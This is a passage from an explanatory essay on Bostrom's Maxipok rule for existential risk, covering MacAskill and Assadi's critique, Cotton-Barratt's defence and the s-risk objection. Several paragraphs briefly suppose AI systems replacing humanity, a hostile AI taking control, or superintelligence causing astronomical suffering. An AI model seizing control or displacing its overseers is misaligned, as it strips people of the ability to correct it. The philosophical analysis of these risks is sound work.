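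Sorting outcomes into pass and fail could also be right if goodness has a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. A free and peaceful society of a hundred billion happy people already seems close to the best that could happen. Few people would give it up for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. But if the ceiling is too low, the world may be close to it already, and if it is too high, most futures will fall well short. And if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain many other civilisations, humanity's contribution could be such a small part of the total that doubling it would almost double the value it adds.

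Even if there is a low limit to how good a future can be, there doesn't seem to be a limit to how bad suffering can make it. Ten solar systems full of beings in agony would seem about ten times as bad as one. Bad futures could then range from slightly bad to vastly worse than extinction, instead of clustering near zero. In that case, even a tiny chance of enormous suffering could make human survival bad on average, which would not support Maxipok.

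The last defence of Dichotomy is that the best way to use resources may be so much better than the others that any future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi take this to require a thousandfold difference. Future people won't choose arrangements of matter at random, so the fact that nearly every possible arrangement is worthless doesn't support this defence. They point out that General Motors makes cars even though nearly every arrangement of matter is not a car. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of their physical cause, which suggests a narrower range. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

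Even if the best use of resources is far better than any other, different groups may control different parts of space. If those with 30% of the resources put them to the best use and the others achieve little, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. A small change in the groups' shares would then change the value of the future, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

Division among very many groups could bring the clusters back. If 10,000 equal groups each had an independent 30% chance of choosing the best use, the total value would be between 29% and 31% of the maximum about 97% of the time, so almost every surviving future would be worth about the same. But Dichotomy also requires that people can't move the clusters. If spreading better values raised each group's chance from 30% to 33%, the surviving future would be a tenth better on average.

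MacAskill and Assadi's broadest argument is that nobody knows which of these pictures is right. Averaging a two-peaked distribution of futures with a spread-out one still leaves some futures in the middle. They reject the argument that Dichotomy should dominate the decision, even if it is unlikely, because the stakes are far higher if it is true. They think that by this reasoning, the decision would end up depending on the most extreme view anyone can think of. If a view on which the best use is a thousand times better than the others outweighs more moderate views, a view on which it is a hundred thousand times better will outweigh that one in turn, unless the second view is at least a hundred times less likely.

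Someone could accept all this and still follow Maxipok because they think everything short of catastrophe fades with time, as empires fall and values change. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this century may bring changes that never fade. An AI system that can do most of what people can might enforce a constitution indefinitely by making exact copies of itself and checking them against backups. Groups that settle other star systems may be able to hold them forever if distance makes attack too difficult. MacAskill and Assadi judge, without a calculation, that such a lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

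They also point out that the fading argument supports a different rule. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, we should maximise the probability that some civilisation descended from ours survives. A civilisation of AIs that had replaced humanity would count, so the rule would give people no reason to work on keeping AI under control.

MacAskill and Assadi still want people to work on preventing catastrophe. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, they propose that people also work on any event where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the first laws on the rights of digital minds and the rules for dividing up outer space.

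### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom presented Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has also argued against following it everywhere, bases his reply on this in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He argues that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and that one bad case doesn't refute it. He says it should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might use. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose a very strong version of Maxipok, which needed an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to support it.

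Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version more plausible. He suggests that most of the changes that could lock in a worse future would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. Those changes would count as existential catastrophes, so a person following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. If he is right, the world government that reduces the future's value by exactly 5% is a rare case.

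A practical argument also supports Maxipok. Rival governments that could never agree on an ideal future might still agree not to cause extinction. But that agreement covers only the clearest failures, and governments would soon disagree about whether a stable dictatorship counts as a catastrophe.

The world government example is also artificial because it puts the loss at 5%. Nobody could measure such a loss in advance, so a rule that ignores it avoids one source of error. But ignoring it also biases the rule in one direction. Someone who follows the rule strictly will accept any loss of freedom or diversity short of a catastrophe in exchange for a slightly lower risk of extinction. A good rule of thumb would need to include a way to identify when that loss is large.

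Doubt about what counts as "OK" can give Maxipok a reason to reject an authoritarian world government. Suppose a normal future certainly passes, but people aren't sure whether a future under the government does. Without the government, the chance of an OK outcome is 99%. With it, the chance is 100% minus the probability that the authoritarian future falls below the threshold. If that probability is more than 1%, Maxipok favours rejecting the government. Castagnoli and Li Calzi's result implies that anyone who applies Maxipok with a range of possible thresholds has a graded objective.

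Cotton-Barratt thinks the best futures come from having a good process of reflection in charge, and that there is something of a race to get one in place before a bad one takes over (*Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*). This gives people a goal beyond survival without requiring them to decide now what the best future looks like.

### Futures worse than extinction

Maxipok also treats all failures as equal, and some writers think this is its more serious fault. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* objects that Bostrom's definition "lumps together" extinction and futures containing vast amounts of suffering. On many moral views, extinction isn't the worst outcome. People who give special weight to preventing suffering may see a far greater difference between an empty universe and a hellish one than between an empty universe and a happy one.

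Researchers call the danger of such suffering an s-risk. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that is a by-product of a large project, suffering that powerful beings inflict on purpose, and suffering that arises without anyone causing it. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that s-risks are about as severe and as likely as extinction, and that a superintelligent AI could either cause them or help prevent them.

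Maxipok ignores how bad each failure is. Suppose one policy has a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of extinction, while another has a 95% chance of a good future, a 3% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of astronomical suffering. Someone who follows Maxipok chooses the second policy because it makes an OK outcome more likely. But if a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the suffering −10, the first policy has an expected value of 0.90 and the second 0.75. The first is better whenever the suffering is more than 2.5 times as bad as the good future is good. The second policy makes failure less likely but its worst form much worse, as happens when an investor borrows to improve the odds of reaching a goal.

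This choice doesn't always arise, because some work reduces both dangers. Preventing a hostile AI from taking control could avert both extinction and the suffering the AI would have caused. Where the two goals conflict, replacing Maxipok with a rule to minimise the probability of an s-risk would only draw the line between pass and fail in a different place. A galaxy of thriving planets, each with as much suffering as Earth has now, might contain enough in total to count as an s-risk, and the new rule would then treat it as equal to a galaxy built for torture.
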